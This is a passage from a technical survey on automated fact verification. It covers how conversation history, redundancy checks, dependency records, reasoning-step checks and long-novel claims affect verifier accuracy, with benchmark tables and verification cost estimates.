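In most of the tests so far, the fact and the source contained everything that a correct verdict required. With $a$ for the fact and $C$ for the source, an entailment check is a function of two inputs:

$$\text{verdict} = V(a, C)$$

In a conversation, the verdict can also depend on $H$, the record of earlier turns:

$$\text{verdict} = V(a, C, H)$$

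The third input, the conversation record, matters when changing it would change the verdict on the same fact and source. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of factual claims in chatbot conversations, gives the example "It was released in 2010". Suppose the source is a table of Apple's release dates. The table supports the fact if the conversation was about the first iPad, but contradicts it if the conversation was about the iPad 2, which came out in 2011.

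### Reference, support and contradiction

A verifier may need the earlier conversation, $H$, to work out what a fact, $a$, refers to. A program can resolve these references before verification by using $H$ to rewrite the fact in a self-contained form, $a' = R(a, H)$. The verifier then runs an ordinary entailment check, $V(a', C)$.

The record may also contain the support for a fact. A program can add a set $S$ of earlier statements to the source and compute $V(a', C \cup S)$. This is still an entailment check, but someone has to decide which statements belong in $S$. If every earlier turn counts as evidence, a false statement can be marked as supported just because the assistant said it before.

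Finally, a fact may contradict an earlier turn. This needs a separate verdict, because a source can support a fact that conflicts with the record. Suppose a museum's chatbot first gives the opening time as nine and later as ten, and the museum's website gives ten. The later statement is supported, and it also contradicts the earlier one. (Whether it counts as a correction is a question about facts that change over time.)

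### Rewriting a fact so that it stands alone

A rewritten fact can contain too little context or too much. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a statement that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A verifier that receives only the name may find a page about a different Ann Jansson and accept a false statement. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. But if the statement also includes her birth date and club, many pages about the right person won't support all of it, because they don't mention those details.

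Gunjal and Durrett turn this into two criteria. *Decontextuality* requires that the rewritten fact, read alone, means what the original meant in context. *Minimality* chooses among the rewrites that pass this test:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

Here $M$ is the set of possible rewrites and $E(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support rewrite $m$. "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player" because more documents will support it. Nobody can count all these documents, so in practice the formula is a guide to which detail to add.

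Gunjal and Durrett tested for rewrites that add too much, using 812 facts from ChatGPT answers. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the facts with two prompts, a simple one and the one from SAFE. One rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a statement about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album", which adds the information that the album is a compilation. For each rewrite that added a fact, a model wrote an article that supported the answer's other facts but left out the added one. The verifier then accepted the original fact but rejected the rewrite in 3.9% of cases with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simple prompt.

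Some of these additions were necessary, such as "In the US" before a statement about the April 15 tax deadline. Gunjal and Durrett judged the addition unnecessary in 1.7% of all cases with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. At those rates, a biography with 40 facts would contain roughly one to four with unnecessary additions that could lead to a wrong verdict. Fewer verdicts than that would be wrong with ordinary sources, because the added detail was deliberately left out of the test articles.

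The test for adding too little used 726 facts from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. The verifier compared each fact with the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The last two columns show two kinds of error on supported facts, each as a share of all 726 facts.

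| Form of the fact | Average words | Accuracy | Matched several people | Matched nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original atomic fact | 7.6 | 68.7% | 16.2% | 1.8% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 9.2% | 4.8% |

All three ways of rewriting helped, mainly because fewer facts matched several people. However, the added details also left more supported facts without any matching page. The differences between the three methods on 726 facts are too small to rank them.

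Rewriting the facts also did little to stop the verifier, a small specialist model, from accepting unsupported ones. It accepted 78% of them in their original form and 61% after the best rewriting.

Gunjal and Durrett's own method produces "molecular facts". GPT-4 Turbo first uses its internal knowledge to identify whether several people share a name and what detail, such as a profession, would tell them apart. It then adds that detail to the fact. In a sample of 25 facts, people judged 52% of these rewrites both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simple prompt. SAFE's prompt usually added too little and the simple prompt too much. The method probably fails for namesakes absent from the model's training data.

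A rewrite can also change what the verifier checks. In an example from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Tarantino is a director, but the new statement is false. *DnDScore* therefore gives the verifier both versions, so that it can check the short one and use the long one to understand what it means.

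On the same set of biographies, the average score was 33% with bare facts and 46% when a model had rewritten each fact. With both versions in the prompt, the average ranged from 42% to 62%, depending on how the researchers produced the facts and the context. These scores alone don't show which method is closest to human verdicts, but they do show that factuality scores are hard to compare if the rewriting differed.

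It's also hard to tell by reading a fact whether it has enough context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "John Smith supports government regulations." This looks complete, but Smith said it on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a search might find him opposing the regulation of AI. A fact about "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency has enough context even though it looks vague, because only one court fits.

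Metropolitansky and Larson propose checking a fact twice, once as written and once with as much context as possible. They count missing context as a problem only if it changes the verdict. They note an exception, the statement that "Miller has been described as an architect", which was taken from a sentence about the architect of Trump's immigration policies. Both versions may be judged supported, but the evidence for the short one could concern a different Miller who designs buildings. A careful check therefore also compares the evidence for the two versions.

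### How VISTA keeps a record of the conversation

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, use the record for all three purposes. Their verifier, VISTA, checks conversations in which an assistant answers from a retrieved document. It processes each of the assistant's turns as follows:

1. A model reads the turn together with the conversation so far and splits it into claims, replacing pronouns with names. It also lists what the turn takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique.
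2. For each claim, the model receives the turn's document and a list of claims kept from earlier turns, and answers "verified" or "unverifiable". By default it doesn't see the conversation itself at this step.
3. The model sorts the unverifiable claims into "contradicted", "lacking evidence", "out of scope" (mainly opinions and personal experiences) and "abstention" (such as "I don't know").
4. The program adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the list, drops the others and moves on to the next turn. At the end of the conversation it adds up the labels.

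In one conversation, a speaker mentions that everyone called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll, and VISTA adds this to its list. The same speaker later calls "him" the king of rock and roll and compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. VISTA needs the conversation to work out that "him" means Elvis. The document for the later turn, which is about Jackson, supports the claim about Jackson but not the one about Elvis, so VISTA verifies the Elvis claim from its list. Without the list, it would label that claim "lacking evidence".

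If the model wrongly verifies a claim, that claim goes on the list and becomes evidence for checking later ones. The same happens if the model mistakes an unsupported factual claim for an opinion, because out-of-scope claims also go on the list.

### Human verdicts and the uneven effect of size

To test VISTA, three linguistics students labelled claims from 140 conversations. DeepSeek-V3 had split the turns into claims, and the students could correct, add or delete them. Agreement between them was high on the claims they had in common, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it works for any number of raters.

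After settling disagreements, Lewis and colleagues had 888 labelled claims: 418 verifiable, 213 lacking evidence, 227 out of scope, 22 abstentions and only 8 contradicted. The table gives each model's accuracy on the five labels. The other columns are calculated from the published counts, counting every claim that people did not label verifiable as unsupported. The last column gives the share of the 213 claims lacking evidence that the model called verified or out of scope, and that would therefore enter VISTA's list.

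| Verifier | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Wrongly added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 13% | 8% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.7% | 16% | 6% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 16% | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 24% | 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 35% | 6% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8% | 41% | 4% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.7% | 35% | 2% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4% | 29% | 9% | 92% |

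The three strongest models lead, but larger models did no better within the Qwen and Llama families. The two Llama models are nearly tied, five claims apart. Qwen3-32B accepted 48 more unsupported claims than Qwen3-8B. Even if the two Qwen models never accepted the same unsupported claim, McNemar's test gives a z of about 2.9, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

In both families the larger model was more lenient, but in PwC's citation test larger models tended to be stricter, so size doesn't reliably predict the direction of a verifier's errors. Lewis and colleagues gave all eight models the same prompts, without adapting them to any model. The open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models ran with compressed weights, and GPT-5 ran with default or low reasoning settings. Better settings might change the models' ranking.

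The last column matters most for long conversations. Even with GPT-5, more than a quarter of the claims lacking evidence would be added to the list, where a later check could treat them as established. With Mistral 7B, nearly all would be added, mostly because the model misclassified them as opinions.

### When the list made no difference

Lewis and colleagues tested parts of VISTA separately on FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages. With DeepSeek-V3 as the verifier, accuracy on 2,229 turns was 81.70%. Without the list of earlier claims, it was 81.74%, a difference of about one turn. Hiding the conversation from the model that splits turns into claims lowered accuracy to 77.24%, and removing the worked examples lowered it to 70.17%. On this material, the earlier conversation helped resolve references but did not help find support for claims.

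The benchmark was very unlikely to show a benefit from support in earlier turns. Lewis and colleagues point out that annotators for datasets of this kind had instructions to judge each turn against its document alone. A turn that only the earlier conversation supports may therefore be labelled "unverifiable", and a verifier that correctly finds the support is then marked wrong.

Their own annotators, who did see the conversation, changed eight of 227 turns from unverifiable to verifiable. Six of these needed earlier context. In one, "the EDM-pop duo" is clear only if the reader knows that the previous turn was about the Chainsmokers. Such cases are rare in this material, at under 3% of turns, though they may be more common in longer conversations.

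### When the record decided the verdict

The record made a large difference on contradictions between turns. The test data came from *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet. When the other speaker asks about practice, a chat model answers for the first speaker, "I don't do ballet myself".

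Three people judged each response. A response counted as contradictory if at least two saw a contradiction, and as consistent only if none did. Responses that only one person flagged were left out, so the remaining cases are clearer than ordinary ones. Agreement among the raters was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) between 0.41 and 0.47.

Lewis and colleagues tested three versions of VISTA on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent responses. The first was the default, the second added the full conversation to the verification and sorting prompts, and the third was the second without the list of earlier claims. The table gives F1 for finding contradictions. A judge that called every response contradictory would score 66.7.

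| Verifier | List only (default) | List and conversation | Conversation only | One prompt for the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

Adding the conversation helped every model, because a list of separate claims can omit the connection between them. Lewis and colleagues give the example of one claim that the assistant's brother lives out of town and another that he lives in the city. In isolation, these could be about two brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that there is only one.

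The wording of VISTA's default prompt may also explain part of GPT-5's low starting score. The prompt defines "contradicted" as a conflict with the reference text, and this dataset has no reference texts. It also treats personal experiences as out of scope, which would cover "I don't do ballet myself". A model that followed these definitions literally would put many contradictions under another label. With the default prompt, GPT-5 found only 15% of the contradictions while GPT-4o found 62%, and it seems unlikely that GPT-5 was so much worse at noticing them.

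When the prompt already included the conversation, removing the list lowered F1 by one point for GPT-5 and 23.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 could evidently find the relevant earlier statement on its own, but Llama needed the list, and its accuracy without it was 50.8%, about chance. Providing the list therefore partly compensates for a weak model's difficulty in searching a conversation.

Even with both the list and the conversation, Llama's accuracy was 58.2%, still 28 points below GPT-5's 86.0%. On the 888 claims, most of which a verifier could judge from the document, the gap between the same two models was 11 points. The two tests use different labels, but the comparison suggests that model capability matters more when a verifier has to compare statements across turns.

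A model's general strength does not reliably predict whether it needs the list. DeepSeek-V3, which came second on the 888 claims, lost 22.7 points without it, almost as much as Llama, while Qwen3-32B lost 4.7. GPT-5 scored highest when it judged the whole response in one prompt. A strong model may therefore not need atomic facts to detect a contradiction, though splitting the response into them still helps to locate it.

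The contradiction data contain no source documents, and Lewis and colleagues could not find a dataset with both contradictions between turns and retrieved documents. Their results therefore don't show how well a verifier handles a conflict between a source and the conversation record. They also provide little evidence about contradictions between distant turns, because 77% of the contradictory responses in the full collection conflict with the statement just before the question, and only 2% with one five turns before it.

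### How much of a conversation helps

*TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of conversation directly. Its dataset contains nearly 12,000 podcast-style dialogues that language models wrote from news articles. More than two thirds of the dialogues come from versions of the articles with false details. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each turn by comparing it with the original article, and human checkers agreed with its factual labels about 93% of the time.

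The verifier was mDeBERTa, a small model (279 million parameters) that the researchers trained on this task. It read automatic transcripts of the spoken dialogues. In this experiment it received no source. The table gives its F1 for detecting false claims.

| Input | English | Russian | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 72.3 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| With three preceding turns | 77.6 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
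| With three turns on each side | 79.3 | 67.4 | 61.9 |
| Full dialogue | 80.3 | 66.5 | 63.7 |

Including three preceding turns raised the score by about five points in each language, more than half of the largest gain from any amount of context. More text did not always help, as the Russian results show. Scores varied by one to three points across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences between windows may be due to chance.

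*Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,131 claims from English dialogues and a different small model. It measured AUC, the probability that the model rates a random true claim above a random false one. AUC was 0.746 with the claim alone, 0.779 with the two preceding sentences, 0.780 with two sentences on each side and 0.819 with the full dialogue. Adding the two sentences after the claim, which a live verifier wouldn't have, therefore raised AUC by only 0.001.

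Models may make these gains without following the conversation as a person would. Without a source, a model can only look for signs that a claim is false, such as doubt from the other speaker. In TRILOGUE, a model that sees the whole dialogue may also learn to recognise dialogues based on altered articles, where false claims are more common. In the English dialogues, every claim is given the label of the one political statement the dialogue was built around, so more text gives the model more chances to identify that statement.

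The correct passage from the article helped mDeBERTa much more than the dialogue context did. With the claim and the passage, its F1 on false claims was 91.2 in English, 84.3 in Russian and 76.3 in Kazakh, which is 18 to 26 points higher than with the claim alone. No verifier in the comparison received both the passage and the dialogue, so the results don't show how much context adds once the source is available. The comparison also doesn't test whether a large language model would benefit from the same windows of dialogue.

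### Choosing how much earlier text to supply

No published window size is safe to copy, but a team can find a suitable one for its own conversations.

1. **Find out which verdicts depend on the record.** Have people label a sample of facts with only the source, then again with the whole conversation. When a verdict changes, they should note whether the reason was a reference, support or a contradiction, and how many turns back the necessary statement was. A random sample may contain few such facts, so add some with pronouns, comparisons or phrases such as "as I mentioned".
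2. **Resolve references before verification.** Give the earlier turns to the model that splits the text, and give the verifier both the original fact and the rewritten one. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction tool puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can see what the model added. It leaves out sentences that it cannot resolve. In a high-stakes setting, a person should review those.
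3. **Decide whether earlier turns count as evidence.** If only sources count, keep the passage that supported an earlier statement and show the verifier that passage again. The verifier can then reject a statement that it wrongly accepted the first time.
4. **Check contradictions separately.** Define a contradiction as a conflict with an earlier turn, and supply those turns word for word. Weaker verifiers should also receive a list of earlier claims. This list should include unsupported claims, marked as such, because an assistant can contradict those too. VISTA's list leaves them out.
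5. **Compare several windows on the same facts.** Run the verifier with no earlier turns, with the last three and with the whole conversation, and measure its false acceptance and false rejection rates for each. Do the same for missed contradictions. Choose the shortest window that performs about as well as the whole conversation, and check that it reaches the statements people needed in the first step. Repeat the comparison after changing the model, because a record that GPT-5 can search unaided may be of little use to a smaller verifier without a list.

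## Judging whether a fact is new, still current or follows from earlier steps

In the conversation tests, earlier turns helped a verifier interpret a fact, find support for it or spot a contradiction. Some checks concern only the earlier text, and each needs a different record of that text.

| Question | What the verifier must have |
|---|---|
| Does this fact add anything new? | The stored facts, or at least those that resemble the new one |
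| Does this conclusion still stand? | Its premises, and any later revision of them |
| Does this step follow? | The question and the preceding steps |
| Is this claim about a book right? | Events from across the book, and what they imply together |

### Comparing a new fact with the stored ones

A support check compares each fact with a source, so twice as many facts need twice as many checks. A novelty check compares facts with one another. The second fact needs one comparison, the third needs two, and the total for $n$ facts is

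$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Comparing every pair of facts takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 facts and about 50 million, roughly a hundred times as many, for 10,000.

Programs avoid most of this work by comparing only facts that look alike. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) represents each fact as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then sends only pairs above a low similarity threshold to a language model, which decides whether the two facts are equivalent. Cho and Lee found that 63.2% of the facts in a collection of US company filings also appeared in another passage, compared with 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for US law and 1.4% for Wikipedia. A novelty check would therefore remove many facts from company filings and very few from Wikipedia articles.

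*AtomMem* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for chatbots, compares each new fact with a small group of stored facts together instead of one at a time. The system selects stored facts about the same people and period, ranks them by similarity and gives the top few to a model, which returns only the part of the new fact that they do not already entail. For example, if one stored fact covers Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in physics and another covers her prize in chemistry, a pairwise test would keep "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" because it is equivalent to neither stored fact, even though it adds nothing to the two combined.

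### Three wordings of the redundancy question

Entailment is only one way to define redundancy, and a different definition can completely change the result. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a chat companion they had run for a month with nine colleagues. Lita wrote notes about itself, and its software was supposed to merge repeated observations. It never merged any, because the similarity test split text at spaces, and the notes were in Japanese and had no spaces.

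The researchers asked GPT-4o whether pairs of notes were redundant, to estimate what a working test would have done. They tried three wordings of the question on the 15 most similar pairs.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Pairs merged |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the notes share an underlying theme | 100% |
| Answer "false" if the subject matter differs | 6.7% |
| Judge the disposition that the notes reveal, not their subject | 40% |

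The model and the pairs were the same each time. A note about a washing machine and one about dumplings have different subjects but can share a theme, such as finding meaning in small things. Whether they reveal the same disposition is a matter of interpretation.

Ikeda and Ishikawa adopted the third wording, and two members of the research team then labelled 100 pairs separately, without seeing GPT-4o's answers. One called 36 pairs redundant and the other 24, with only nine pairs in common. They agreed on 58% of all pairs, compared with 57% expected by chance (kappa 0.02). The sample included 40 pairs that GPT-4o had called redundant, far more than a random sample would. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary pairs, most of which are plainly different. GPT-4o also called more of 398 pairs redundant with the Japanese prompt (5.8%) than with an English translation (0.3%).

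A stronger model can't solve this problem, because there is no settled answer. Even a model that matched the coders on the 58 pairs where they agreed could match only one of them on each of the other 42, so its agreement with them would average 79%. A more capable model might apply one interpretation more consistently, but someone would first have to choose that interpretation.

Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the 184 notes that Lita had written about itself and merged 25.5% of them based on GPT-4o's verdicts. Adjusting for GPT-4o's disagreements with people raised the estimated share to 37.5%, 52.2% or 63.0%, depending on whether the standard was the pairs on which the coders agreed or one coder's labels.

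The purpose of the store can settle what counts as a new fact. If users will ask what happened on a particular day, two episodes that reveal the same trait are both worth keeping. If the store is meant to describe a personality, each note could name the trait it shows, so that the program can compare traits directly. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest this second approach but haven't tested it. They also used only one judge model, so their study doesn't show how much a more capable judge would help once the question is clear.

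### Whether a premise still stands

Suppose the museum chatbot from the previous section gives the opening time as nine. A visitor plans to meet a friend there at 8:45 and books a taxi for 8:15. The chatbot then corrects the opening time to ten. Both plans are still in the conversation, so a verifier that only checks for supporting statements could accept "the taxi should come at 8:15". It also needs to detect that the plan depends on the old opening time.

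In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a *dependency record* for this purpose. A language model reads each turn and assigns it one or more of eight operations: observe, hypothesise, support, undermine, revise, resolve, ask a question, or bring in something not considered before. An ordinary program then updates the record, which lists the claims each claim depends on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

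Let $D^*(c)$ be the claim $c$ together with everything it rests on, directly or through other claims, and let $S$ be the set of claims that are active or resolved. Then

$$c \text{ is grounded exactly when } D^*(c) \subseteq S$$

The taxi booking depends on the meeting time, which depends on the nine o'clock opening. After the correction, the nine o'clock opening is no longer in $S$, so the booking is ungrounded. A grounded claim can still be false, because the test shows only that nobody has withdrawn any of its recorded premises.

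The program can also follow the links in the other direction, from a withdrawn premise to everything that depends on it. It has to follow them to the end, because some claims depend on the premise only indirectly, as the taxi does on the opening time. In 64 test scenarios with the correct links supplied, a one-step search found exactly the right claims in 13, and the full search did so in all 64. GPT-4o, answering the same question from text, was also right on all 64 when given only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, and on 61 when given 51,000 tokens. The full search requires no model call, so its main advantage over GPT-4o in this test was lower cost.

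### Small models with a good record

He and colleagues measured whether the record helped models answer questions correctly. They scored the answers against the benchmarks' own answer keys, so the results don't measure agreement with human judgements of facts. In the ReviseQA benchmark, a model re-evaluates a conclusion after each of seven edits to the premises. The table gives the share of 930 scenarios in which a model answered correctly after both of the first two edits, and the share in which it did so after all seven. "Retrieval" means the model received statements that a search had selected from the edited text.

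| Model | Two edits: raw text | Retrieval | Record | Seven edits: raw text | Retrieval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.127 | 0.356 | 0.544 | 0.008 | 0.149 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.222 | 0.388 | 0.574 | 0.010 | 0.168 | 0.230 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.374 | 0.512 | 0.612 | 0.045 | 0.283 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.277 | 0.416 | 0.511 | 0.015 | 0.123 | 0.157 |
| GPT-4o | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.628 | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.348 |

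Averaged over all depths up to seven edits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.085 with the raw text and 0.396 with the record, while GPT-4o scored 0.345 and 0.508. Qwen2.5-7B with the record therefore beat GPT-4o with the raw text, but it is fairer to compare it with GPT-4o using retrieval, since both models then have help. In that comparison, Qwen2.5-7B was ahead after two edits (0.544 against 0.508) but behind after seven (0.202 against 0.242).

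In these runs, the record came from the benchmark's structured list of edits. When GPT-4o built the record from raw text instead, the scores at these two depths changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, but GPT-4o is a stronger model and had already done much of the small model's work.

Building the record seems to require a more capable model than reading it. He and colleagues tested four models on a scripted conversation in which engineers debug a failure. Given full definitions of the operations and a summary of the current record, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the operations with an F1 of 0.91, GPT-4o with 0.81, Llama 3.1 8B with 0.65 and Qwen2.5-7B with 0.59. Given only the operations' names, all four scored between 0.54 and 0.69, so the two stronger models gained more from the extra information. The conversation had only 13 turns, too few for a firm ranking, but the results suggest using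 a strong model to write the record once and a cheap one to read it many times.

The record helped most when old and new facts were easy to confuse. Another benchmark gives models a stream of numbered facts, replaces 35% to 40% of them later in the stream, and asks for the current values. On questions that require several facts, the five models scored between 0.64 and 0.74 with the record and between 0.04 and 0.13 with retrieval, which returns outdated and current facts together. Some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the official answers. For 64 of the 400 questions, the current facts did not lead to the official answer, and 61 of those official answers depended on a replaced fact.

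The advantage was much smaller on long, open-ended conversations. When someone had revised a premise, the average score was 0.249 with the record and 0.202 with retrieval. When every premise still stood, it was 0.347 with the record and 0.353 with retrieval. A record is therefore worth building only if revisions are common or missing them would cause serious problems.

### Source support and logical correctness

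A step in an argument can be wrong because a fact is unsupported or because a conclusion does not follow. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, label these two errors separately in REVEAL, a dataset of step-by-step answers from three language models. One answer gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures.

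Annotators first decide whether a step introduces outside knowledge, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both. For outside knowledge, they compare the step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and label it fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported. For inferences, they read the question and the preceding steps, assume all outside facts are correct, and decide whether the step follows. If an earlier inference was wrong, the logical label for later inferences is undefined.

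Splitting the work lets annotators concentrate on one kind of judgement at a time. Five people labelled each answer for each task, but agreement was still modest (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for source support and 0.46 for logic). The researchers moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement into a separate set. Annotators who disagreed about logic often disagreed about calculations or units, and those who disagreed about support often disagreed about how much general knowledge they could use.

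The main test set has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps. About 77% of the answers contain a step without full support, and 18.5% contain a logical error. The researchers checked 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were factually correct.

The table gives macro F1 for both labels. The T5 model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on entailment data, while the others are general models.

| Verifier | Support by a source | Logical correctness |
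|---|---|---|
| T5 specialist | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The specialist was the best verifier at judging whether a source supports a fact, but the worst at judging whether an inference follows from earlier steps. About 80% of the inferences were correct, so a verifier that accepted every one would have a macro F1 of about 44, only three points below the specialist. PaLM-2-L scored 30 points higher than the specialist on inferences but slightly lower on source support. Testing source support alone would therefore not reveal that the specialist is nearly useless for checking inferences. MiniCheck, another specialist, showed a similar gap between its results on summaries and on claims that require calculation.

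Checking steps separately also helped when the goal was a single verdict on the whole answer. PaLM-2-L scored 61.9 when it judged an answer in one go and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the steps. GPT-3 rose from 35.6 to 71.9. GPT-5 did better with a single prompt when looking for contradictions in conversation, so newer models might not need to check steps separately. The models in the REVEAL test date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models, but support and logic need separate tests whichever model is used.

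### Claims about whole books

A claim about a novel may depend on events hundreds of pages apart, and sometimes on something the author only implies. Paying people to read each book just to label claims about it would be expensive. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) instead hired people who had already read a recent novel. These readers judged 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 books as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. Each reader took about 11 hours to judge five summaries of one book.

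Kim and colleagues tested verifiers on 723 of these claims, leaving out partly supported and unverifiable ones. The best was Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, but its F1 for unfaithful claims was only 58.2. Verifiers did worse with only the readers' quotations than with retrieved passages or the full book. A short quotation can be enough for someone who remembers the plot but not for a model that has seen nothing else. Half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to reject. For example, one reader rejected a claim that a character had "stirred up tensions" with a servant because the scene only showed someone being protective.

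*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) made the labels easier to check. For its NoCha benchmark, readers of 67 novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim, which differ only in a detail about the same event or character. A model is given one claim at a time and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Always answering "true" would therefore score zero, and random guessing would score 25%.

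GPT-4o had the best result in 2024, judging 55.8% of pairs correctly. New readers of six of the books agreed with 97.4% of the labels for single claims. If their errors were independent, they would judge both claims correctly in about 95% of pairs, which is a fairer comparison with GPT-4o's result.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 41.0% of pairs right, fewer than the older Claude 3 Opus, which got 49.4%. On average, models did better on pairs that needed only a sentence or two of evidence (59.8%) than on those that needed the whole book (41.6%). The size of that gap is uncertain because Karpinska and colleagues labelled only 121 pairs by the amount of evidence they required, and about 15 of those needed just a sentence or two.

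GPT-4o scored higher with the full book than with retrieved excerpts. On the pairs that the main closed models had in common, it scored 28.9% with five excerpts, 51.0% with 50 and 58.2% with the full book.

### Newer results on long fiction

Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that by February 2025 OpenAI's o1-preview had raised the best NoCha score to 67.4%. They also trained small models on synthetic claims about older novels. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on their synthetic test but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Their claims came from model-written chapter outlines, while the readers who wrote NoCha's claims often chose details that an outline would leave out. Testing the small model only on synthetic claims would greatly overestimate how well it handles claims written by readers.

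Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, asked seven leading models to report a novel's plot, the state of its fictional world and how much time had passed in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average NoCha book.

*Narrative World Model* (2026) tested newer models on 176 questions about long fiction, varying the evidence the models received.

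| Evidence supplied | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The correct chapters | 100% | 99.4% |
| Results from the paper's own graph-based memory | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| Results from Graphiti, another memory system | 57.4% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Changing the evidence made a difference of more than 80 points, compared with at most 14 for changing the model. Opus 4.8 had helped decide the correct answers, so its perfect score is weak evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 175 correct answers out of 176 are stronger evidence.

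These results can't be compared directly with NoCha's, because the models answered questions instead of judging paired claims and were given the right chapters. They still suggest that for strong models in 2026, finding the relevant parts of a story is harder than understanding them. A team checking claims about long narratives should therefore measure how often its search finds the necessary chapters before paying for a stronger verifier.

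When a model has written a summary in stages, the intermediate summaries can guide the search for evidence. The method in *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) starts from the final summary and works back through the intermediate ones to the original text, selecting evidence at each stage. If an intermediate summary supports a claim but the original text does not, the path also indicates where the error probably entered. On book summaries and on answers drawn from large news collections, the method outperformed the alternatives tested, but it works only if the summarising program saved its intermediate texts.

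## Checking large numbers of facts at an affordable cost

A team that checks 10,000 answers with 30 facts each needs 300,000 verdicts. At the roughly $4 that Min and colleagues paid to have a person check one short biography, the job would cost about $40,000. A model does it for far less, but it usually reads the source again for every fact, and that rereading makes up most of the bill:

$$\text{bill} = \frac{N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

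Here $N$ is the number of verdicts, $t$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads or writes per verdict, and $p$ is the price in dollars per million tokens.

Suppose each check uses a source passage of 1,000 tokens, instructions of 150 and a fact of 50, and the model replies with a single word. Checking 300,000 facts then takes 360 million input tokens, of which 300 million are source text. This costs $36 at $0.10 per million tokens and $1,800 at $5 per million. If the model also writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the total cost more than doubles. Web searches add to the cost of a verifier such as SAFE.

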